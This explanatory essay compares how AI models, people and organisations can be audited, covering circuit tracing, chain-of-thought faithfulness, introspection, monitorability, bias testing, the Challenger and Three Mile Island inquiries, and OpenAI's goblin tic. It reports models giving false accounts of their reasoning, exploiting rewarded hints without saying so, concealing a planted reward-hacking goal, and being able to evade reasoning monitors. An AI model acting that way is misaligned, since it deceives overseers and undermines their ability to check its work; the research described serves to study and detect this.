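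When the researchers suppressed the part of the model that registers a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern wasn't perfect, since suppressing the 9 gave 91, where 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The model also used the same table entry when nobody had asked for a sum. In one case, it had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998.

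Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people describe carrying the 1, but it learned to do arithmetic because training adjusted its parameters towards right answers, whatever method produced them. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match the method. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people, who often gave explanations that a stranger could have given.

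The model's reply is a good justification because it shows that 95 is correct, but it is a false account of how the model reached that answer. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed the reply might trust the model with twelve-digit sums. The model combined a rough estimate with a memorised last digit, which isn't guaranteed to work for numbers that long.

### How researchers trace an answer

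Each neuron in a network takes part in many unrelated tasks, so a list of the active ones explains very little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the first, using building blocks called features that are easier to interpret. The second network has 30 million features, but only a small number are active at any one time. To find out what a feature stands for, a researcher reads passages of text in which it is active and gives it a label such as "Texas" or "number ending in 6".

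The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference from the original model. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size gives an idea of how much the explanation leaves out.

Software then draws a graph of influences, from the words of the prompt through the active features to one word of the output. Even for a short prompt, the graph is far too large to read, so the software removes the weaker connections and the researchers group related features by hand. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the simplified graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". A weaker path led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

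The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also tested a medical question about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs. The model had suggested asking about disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, although nobody had mentioned that condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because the method holds parts of the network fixed, which guarantees certain results. The researchers put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

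These demonstrations are impressive, but they are the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. It also takes a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

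Each graph explains a single output token. At three hours a token, a reply of 400 tokens would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of full-time work, and most of the graphs would give little insight. An investigator rarely needs all 400. To learn why a letter contains "refused" rather than "approved", she can start with that word. But many decisions have no single word to start from, because the model reached them gradually over several pages.

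The method also has blind spots. It took for granted how the model moves information from one word of the text to another, a process called attention, so the graphs could show what the model did with a piece of information but not why it had picked that piece out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover some of this four months later. Graphs also show what was active, whereas investigators often want to know why something didn't happen. When a disguised request tricked the model into starting to give dangerous instructions, the graph did not show Lindsey and colleagues why the model hadn't refused. They compared it with graphs of other requests and guessed that the model had not yet connected the dangerous subject with the fact that someone was asking for instructions. When they tested this by activating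 the missing feature, the model refused.

Other researchers can check this kind of work. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts replications and extensions by people from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

### Working that comes before the answer

The model gave its explanation about carrying the 1 after it had answered, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. A chain of thought, however, is written before the answer and contributes to it, so the written steps may be the ones that led to the answer.

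A language model's explanation of its answer sometimes matches how it reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that needed the square root of 0.64. Their graph of the model's internal steps showed it working from the square root of 64, as its text said. They also gave it a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out unaided. In one attempt it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. In another, they told it what answer a person had got by hand. The graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it, but its text presented the steps in the usual forward order. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match. They chose these examples knowing roughly what they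 might find, and they admit that an audit without such expectations would be harder.

Most research on this question varies the prompt rather than examining the inside of the model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two early models questions preceded by worked examples. In some prompts, they reordered the answer options in the examples so that the correct one was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it. Of 426 explanations that supported the answer the researchers had steered towards, only one mentioned the influence. The stockings experiment, which varied position on a table instead of position in a list of answers, had nearly the same result.

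Unlike the models of 2023, later models were specially trained to reason, and many people hoped that their much longer written reasoning would be more honest. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or data that seemed to contain the answer key. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers trained models in settings where a hint reliably earned a reward, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also reports cases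 in which a model wrote that it saw no hint in the question and used the hint anyway.

In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the working acknowledged the hint as a reason in 70 per cent of these cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, almost twice its earlier figure.

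The result depends heavily on the scoring method. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same cases in three ways: with a search for telltale phrases, with that search plus a panel of three AI judges for the cases where it found nothing, and with the single, stricter AI judge from the main study.

| Model | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Stricter judge |
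|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. The methods disagree mostly about hints that give the professor's opinion or an answer the model had supposedly given before. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, the search and panel counted the model's written reasoning as acknowledging the hint, but the stricter judge did not think the answer depended on the hint. An auditor would have the same trouble with a recruiter who remarked on an applicant's accent and then gave inexperience as the reason for rejecting them.

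By a rough count of keywords, Young also found that models referred to the hint in about 88 per cent of their workings but only 29 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since a final answer is normally a summary and leaves most things out. Either way, a rejected applicant sees only the answer, and the company may not keep the working.

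*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and this is surely right about some cases. A model might see the professor's opinion, work through the chemistry with that answer in mind, and write down steps it did rely on. That account is incomplete rather than invented, but it is a poor one for an auditor who wants to know whether the professor's opinion made the difference.

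Inserted hints are also rather artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem in ordinary questions, for instance by asking a model two questions that should get opposite answers and checking whether it argued for the same answer to both. Reasoning models did better than others but still failed sometimes. It seems fair to treat a chain of thought as testimony that is often informative but needs checking. That makes it more trustworthy than the model's story about carrying the 1, and not obviously less trustworthy than the recruiter's letter.

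### Whether a model can observe itself

Models may still have some access to their own workings. Several researchers tested this directly in 2025, and the models did better than the addition example would suggest.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly chosen weights. For example, the weights might strongly favour natural light and count slightly against quiet streets. When the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute, their reports matched the trained weights fairly well. Further training in describing their choices made the reports more accurate, even for choices that this training hadn't covered. Because the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people generally like, the way Nisbett and Wilson's readers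 seemed to. However, training a preference into a model may also teach it the matching description, without the model observing the choice itself.

Jack Lindsey tried a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's pattern of activity for a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model he tested, noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the most favourable setting. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

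Lindsey also ran an experiment on a model similar to a choice-blindness experiment. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually answered that the word was a mistake. If he had also planted the pattern for "bread" in its earlier activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word and to make up a reason for it. So the model seems to check its words against some trace of what it had been about to say. This check would be a real form of self-observation, although an experimenter can fool it.

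In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues offered a possible explanation for this mixture of success and failure in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They report that only part of a model's internal activity is in a form the model is ready to put into words. The model can report the contents of this part, hold them in mind on request, and use them for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning, while much other processing happens outside it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how her brain keeps her upright. If this is right, models could describe some of their own processing fairly well and the rest very poorly. The last-digit pathway in the addition example may be outside the part that models can report, but nobody seems to have checked.

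The idea comes from a theory of consciousness, and two neuroscientists associated with that theory examined the work before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with the Anthropic team, some of which led to new experiments. A map of what a model can report would help an investigator judge which of its reports she can rely on, and she doesn't need to settle whether anything in the model is conscious to use it.

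### Reading the working as it appears

A chain of thought can also be used for monitoring. A person, or more often another AI model, reads it while the work is going on and raises an alarm if it mentions, say, deleting records. This is a form of real-time understanding, and researchers call a model's suitability for it monitorability. Monitoring can work even if the text doesn't mirror the computation, as long as bad behaviour usually leaves some sign in the text. This is a reasonable hope on hard tasks, because a model that needs to write out its steps to succeed can't easily omit the important ones.

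In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, put their names to a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Gizmodo recalled the paper a year later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's own documentation reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most lengths of output.

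In its safety overview, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which the company told the model to evade them, so it shows that the model can do this but not that it tends to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in describing its product this way, though it had no commercial reason to publish the decrease.

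Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which data passes through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. This lets a model do more of its work without text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until a model's reasoning no longer appeared in words at all. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to work towards a common industry standard.

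Developers partly decide how readable a model's reasoning is, and they can make it less readable to gain speed or cut costs. Nobody can redesign a human recruiter's thinking in this way. A reassuring result about the models of 2025 may therefore not apply to those of 2027, and users of either would have no easy way to tell.

### Running the decision again

An investigator who doubts a model's explanation can change one detail and rerun the decision on a copy of the model that doesn't remember the first application, as the recruiter would. With the right tools, she can also suppress or activate particular features while the model decides, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for Texas.

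The best-known argument that this makes machines easier to hold to account is in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018). The paper starts with how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. An employer who rejected an applicant can offer many respectable reasons, and may believe them. Statistics can show a pattern across many decisions, but the lawyers then argue about whether the rejected applicants differed in some way the records don't capture.

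Software separates things that are mixed together in the employer's head. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screening rule, which turns an application into a score, from the training procedure that produced the rule. People decided what the rule should predict, which facts about applicants it could use, and which past cases it would learn from. If they kept records, an investigator can examine each choice, and could find errors such as the American health algorithm's use of costs as a stand-in for illness. She can also test the rule without understanding its formula, by entering any applicants she likes, real or invented, and comparing their scores.

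Researchers have long run similar experiments on people. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with typically white names received about 50 per cent more replies than those with typically Black names. This was strong evidence about employers as a group, but it couldn't show why a particular employer had ignored a particular CV, because nobody could send that employer the same CV under another name without the employer noticing.

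With a language model that sorts applications, the investigator can. Suppose the model rejected an applicant, and the investigator submits the identical file 100 times under the applicant's name and 100 times under a different one. The model's output varies from run to run, so she gets proportions: 60 rejections under the first name and 45 under the second. The standard error of the difference is

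√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07

so a gap of 0.15 is about twice what chance would typically produce. That is suggestive, and another thousand runs would cost little. If the gap persists, then at least 15 in every 60 rejections of this applicant, or a quarter, depended on the name. The investigator still couldn't say whether the original rejection was among them, but she would know far more about this one decision than she could ever learn about the recruiter's.

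She would need to try many names, because language models can react to small changes in wording or layout, and a difference in the model's answers for two names might reflect some peculiarity of those names. Even then, the test wouldn't show why the model had come to treat names that way.

Kleinberg and colleagues said that their argument holds only under suitable regulation. The investigator needs access to the system, and somebody must have kept the data and a record of the design decisions. They were considering fairly simple programs that a developer trains for one purpose, such as predicting which applicants will do well. Each of these conditions is harder to meet for a large language model.

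Anyone with an account can rerun a prompt on most commercial models, but intervening inside a model requires its parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that lets outsiders draw the graphs for several popular models with public parameters, but this doesn't help someone whom a closed model has rejected. An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much access matters. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without being told its objective discovered it. The team that failed could only converse with the model and had neither its parameters nor its training data.

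This is also the closest so far to a direct test of the auditor argument, and the auditors mostly succeeded. But they were experts who knew there might be something to find, and their colleagues had planted a single, fairly distinctive goal. Lindsey and colleagues later used their graphs to study the same kind of model. They found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried. Suppressing the related features cut the probability that the model would show one telltale habit, adding an unrequested rhyme about the poem it had just written, from about 48 to 12 per cent.

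An investigator can ask what the developer of a purpose-built hiring program told it to predict, but a general language model has no such target for hiring. Some of the choices that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to inspect are now made by the employer, who writes the instructions telling the model what to look for. Those instructions are short and easy to read, if the employer kept them. The other choices were made throughout a training process that outsiders can't see, and even the model's owners might struggle to connect them with a particular rejection. The argument therefore still holds fairly well for testing the rule, but it is much weaker for examining how the rule came about.

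Rerunning a decision also requires the exact version of the model, and Young could not be sure that he had it for DeepSeek-R1. His figure of 75 per cent was far above the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues found. He suggested that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the service through which he used the model might have updated it since their test, but he could not say how much each had contributed. DeepSeek has published the model's parameters, so anyone with enough computing power could still test the original version. Once a company withdraws a closed model, only the company can test it, and only if it kept a copy.

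## The Challenger launch decision: an organisation reconstructed twice

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Nobody can rerun the decision to launch it, so investigators had to work from wreckage, documents and people's memories. They had a great deal of all three, yet two reconstructions based on largely the same archive disagree about what went wrong inside NASA.

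### The evening before the launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside pushed the joint slightly open, and a ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second to stop hot gas escaping. Cold hardened the rubber and slowed its movement into the gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared this to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

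Forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) on the morning of the launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. After that flight, engineers found jet-black soot between the rings, which showed that gas had got past the first one. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Thiokol's engineers faxed their charts to NASA on the evening of 27 January and explained them in a teleconference. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

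NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center, thought the data gave no new reason to delay the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that another flight had produced soot at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had produced much more, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't.

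Thiokol's managers then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. The senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

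Half an hour later, Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They discussed the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea, but Mulloy and Reinartz did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the issue belonged to his own level of management and had been resolved. Neither Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, nor the launch director knew that Thiokol had objected. Challenger took off at 11.38 the next morning, when the air near the launch pad was at 36°F (2°C).

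The decision was therefore epistemically opaque to the officials responsible for it, although more than thirty people could have told them what they were missing. Boisjoly understood the danger fairly well as the decision was being made, but he could not prove it to anyone with the power to stop the launch.

### What four months of investigation established

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, gave it 120 days to report, and ordered government agencies to supply it with information. The commission was at first meant only to oversee NASA's own inquiry, but a week later it learned in a closed session that Thiokol had initially advised against launching, which NASA had not mentioned. The commission then asked NASA to keep everyone involved in the decision off its investigating teams, and took over much of the investigation itself.

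To find the physical cause, the investigators listed the parts that might have failed and tried to rule them out one by one. Salvage crews recovered about 30 per cent of the orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew) and 20 per cent of the external fuel tank. Most of the tank's emergency explosives turned up intact, so they could not have destroyed it. The main engines had spent almost four weeks under 85 feet of water, but technicians cleaned, dried and baked the memory units of two engine computers and recovered their data. The engines had worked normally until their fuel pressure fell in the last second.

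The evidence against the right-hand booster was much stronger. The booster had begun to leak visibly at 58 seconds, and chemical analysis showed that hot gas from a hole in its side had sprayed the orbiter. The Rogers Commission concluded that the seals between the booster's two lowest segments had failed and that no other part of the shuttle had contributed. Later writers generally accept this conclusion, though they have argued about almost everything else.

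The Rogers Commission reported that its staff interviewed more than 160 people and collected about 6,300 documents, totalling more than 122,000 pages. About 6,000 people from NASA, other agencies and contractors worked on the inquiry or supported it. Clerks indexed each document by subject within a week of its arrival, and the collection went to the National Archives for later researchers.

The Commission also found that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that the officials above them would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

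### A second reading of the archive

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case in 1986 because she wanted an example of organisational misconduct, and the Commission seemed to have found one. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she gave up that idea. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared three supposed violations with NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed them. She spent most of the next decade reconstructing every major decision about the boosters since 1977, and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996.

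Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly discovered O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, sometimes made a repair, and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, this seemed to confirm their analysis, so they used the damage they had already accepted as a standard for judging new damage. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Managers and engineers reached these conclusions together, and some of the engineers who opposed the last launch had helped write the earlier risk assessments.

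She thinks it went on for so long because NASA's tight budgets and crowded schedule had made compromises between safety and cost seem ordinary to everyone. She also thinks that senior officials could miss the danger without anyone hiding it from them. Before each flight, engineers argued over thick packets of charts, sometimes for a whole day, but by the top review the matter had been cut to two pages and ten minutes.

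### Where the two accounts part

Some of the evidence clearly favours Vaughan. In 1985, after serious O-ring damage, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, then waived it for six flights in a row. Vaughan found that a launch constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and allowed an exception. Members of the Commission had wrongly concluded from the waivers that Mulloy ignored a ban on flying.

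Similarly, the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, was astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, and compared the launches to Russian roulette. But the Commission had pulled only the booster charts. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle. She also found a 1981 NASA document explaining that engineers had to decide before each launch whether the risks they couldn't remove were acceptable.

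The choice of witnesses also gave the public a distorted view of what the engineers had thought. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, and the Commission called the seven who opposed the launch but none of those who favoured it. Its staff had interviewed the others, but those transcripts stayed in the archive, and the public hearings showed engineers testifying against managers.

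Vaughan is less convincing about a 1977 memo by Leon Ray of NASA. The Commission reported that Ray had called the design of the joint unacceptable. He had actually called "no change" in the design unacceptable, and he later helped to change it. Vaughan treats the Commission's report as a serious misrepresentation, but if Ray thought it unacceptable to leave the design alone, he presumably thought something was wrong with it.

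The two accounts have more in common than this list suggests. The Rogers Commission wrote that managers first failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". It also complained that no system forced all levels of management to consider waivers, which criticises the rules rather than accusing anyone of breaking them.

The two reconstructions disagree most about the evening before the launch. Aldrich testified that the programme's requirements obliged Marshall to report critical problems to him, whereas Mulloy insisted that he had no duty to report an issue that his level of management had resolved. Both men may have been sincere. Whether Mulloy broke a rule depends on whether the O-rings were still a critical problem after Thiokol changed its advice, and no further document could settle that.

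The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986 and put most of the blame on years of poor technical decisions rather than on poor communication. Social scientists applied the theory of groupthink, which holds that members of a close group suppress their doubts. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* describes this as the dominant explanation until Vaughan's book appeared. The theory fits the silence at the end of the teleconference better than it fits Boisjoly's behaviour, since he had spent the evening voicing his doubts.

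Vaughan sent her manuscript to the participants she had interviewed. Most had known only what happened at their own end of the telephone line, and several said she had helped them understand what they had done. But her account cleared many of them of misconduct, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Boisjoly objected: "You make us sound like puppets." Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, made a related criticism in 1999. He thought Vaughan had used culture to explain the decision when managers had simply used their power to overrule their engineers.

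### Why Lund changed his mind

The Commission worked in conditions about as good as Battistoli's auditor could hope for. It had a president's backing, thousands of helpers and witnesses who mostly cooperated, whereas other institutions have obstructed inquiries for years. It settled the physical cause within four months and established most of the sequence of events. Ten years later, scholars were still arguing about the organisational cause, and nobody had found a way to check the participants' motives except by asking them.

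Lund's motives are the most important, because NASA would not have launched without Thiokol's approval. He told the Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening he instead found himself trying to prove that they would fail, which he couldn't do. He said he had only realised this several days later. Boisjoly had also felt that NASA was demanding proof of failure. He believed the managers were under heavy pressure to launch, but added that he could not speak for them. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

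None of this quite supports the Commission's statement that Thiokol's managers acted "to accommodate a major customer". The motive is plausible, and a manager who had it might not admit it or might not know it. Lund arrived at his explanation about the switched roles after the crash, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that he could also have been sincere but mistaken.

Participants disagreed about what they had heard. After an earlier call at 5.45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood that Thiokol wanted a delay, while Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought the company was only raising questions. Mulloy's most famous remark was "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that the quotation was out of context and he couldn't remember when he had said it.

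Earlier decisions offer some evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Vaughan notes that the booster engineers who opposed this launch had previously caused a two-month delay, and that Challenger had already been delayed three times. NASA was evidently willing to delay a launch when it accepted the reason. This counts against the idea that managers would put the schedule above everything else, though it can't show how much the schedule influenced the four people in Utah that night.

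### Judging the decision after the crash

Hindsight makes all these judgements harder. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called hindsight bias, in 1975 by giving people a short description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different people different endings, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the description. People who were told no ending put the probability of a British victory at about one in three, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half. When Fischhoff later asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they still rated the outcome they had been told about as more likely than people who had been told no ending did.

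Vaughan thinks that it led the Commission to look mainly for bad decisions and for witnesses who could explain them. It can also make the engineers' evidence look clearer than it was. That evening, people compared the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, and since soot had appeared at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature didn't seem to matter much. The Commission later added the flights without damage:

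| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The pattern is striking, and in principle somebody could have found it before the launch, because the flights had already taken place. Nobody did, and the comparison is much easier to think of after a shuttle has been lost on a cold morning. Even a perfect argument for delay could only have established a risk. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings that an engineer who claimed to have proved that every joint would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

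Hindsight can't account for all of the evidence, however. Thiokol's engineers wrote on a chart that they recommended against launching, and they faxed it before the launch. But the officials' testimony that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the recommendation came after the accident. The Commission relied partly on this testimony when it concluded that the launch would probably not have gone ahead if they had known.

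### The problem of many hands

Knowing what each person did doesn't settle who was responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. At Thiokol, Lund changed his recommendation after NASA's objections. Hardy wouldn't launch without the contractor's approval, which he then received in writing. Lucas, Marshall's director, had seen that approval and thought the matter closed, and Aldrich and Moore hadn't heard about the dispute, so each of the five could say that somebody else was responsible.

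The day after the Commission published its report, two senators complained that it had not identified clearly enough who was to blame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Begins Own NASA Probe* (1986). Vaughan's account makes blame even harder to assign, because she argued that new people in the same jobs would have faced the same pressures. She concluded that replacing managers would not prevent another accident. She predicted that one would happen, and in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth.

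Thompson did not think that the problem excused anyone. He rejected holding only the person at the top responsible, and also holding everyone responsible together, because both overlook what particular officials did. He thought we should ask what each official contributed, what they could have known and whether they could have acted differently. Mulloy could have mentioned the O-rings when he telephoned Aldrich about the ships, whatever the culture at Marshall. An inquiry can provide the facts for such a judgement, but people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much blame Mulloy deserves.

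### Three Mile Island

Thiokol and NASA could have waited for a warmer day, but on 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had to act while still working out what was happening. Pumps failed at about four in the morning, the reactor shut down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. One gauge indicated too much water because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water past it, so the operators cut back the emergency supply that would have protected the reactor. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes.

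Perrow made this accident the central example of his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that the operators could not have understood the plant in time for it to help. In some systems, small failures combine in ways nobody has foreseen, and one step follows another too quickly for people to stop and investigate. Perrow thought such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however careful their staff are. He also objected to calling the operators' actions errors, since they were reasonable responses to what the instruments showed and looked wrong only to people who already knew about the valve.

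A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny explained the main sequence of failures in about six months. It put more weight than Perrow did on the operators' mistakes, though it also blamed their training and the design of the control room. The condition of the reactor took longer to establish because nobody could safely look inside. In the mid-1980s, engineers lowered cameras and probes into the reactor and learned that about half of the core had melted.

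## Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins: a model's habit traced to its training

*Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's light-hearted account of why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, describes the kind of inquiry that the auditor argument seems to rule out. OpenAI found the cause mainly by counting words and comparing scores from training. It can also look inside its models whenever it likes, whereas engineers at Three Mile Island waited years to look inside the reactor.

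### From a complaint to a reward

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. The company checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and nobody at OpenAI found the increases especially alarming.

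A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned them even more often, and a second analysis turned up a clue. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for it. One of these, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore far more common with it than without it:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78 times

The personality was a set of standing instructions that told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". These might encourage whimsy, but the part OpenAI published doesn't mention goblins, so the investigators looked at how they had trained the model to follow such instructions.

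Some of that training was reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a task, a scoring system gives each one a number called a reward, and a computer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can combine several reward signals, for example one for correctness and another for tone. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing those words. If the words had no effect on the scores, this would have happened in about half of the datasets.

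This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of all mentions came from other responses. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only with those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy responses to the others.

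OpenAI also found that the habit could reinforce itself. In supervised fine-tuning, a model that has already learned to write is trained further to imitate example answers, some of which earlier models wrote. If those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its own answers may then be used to train the one after. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

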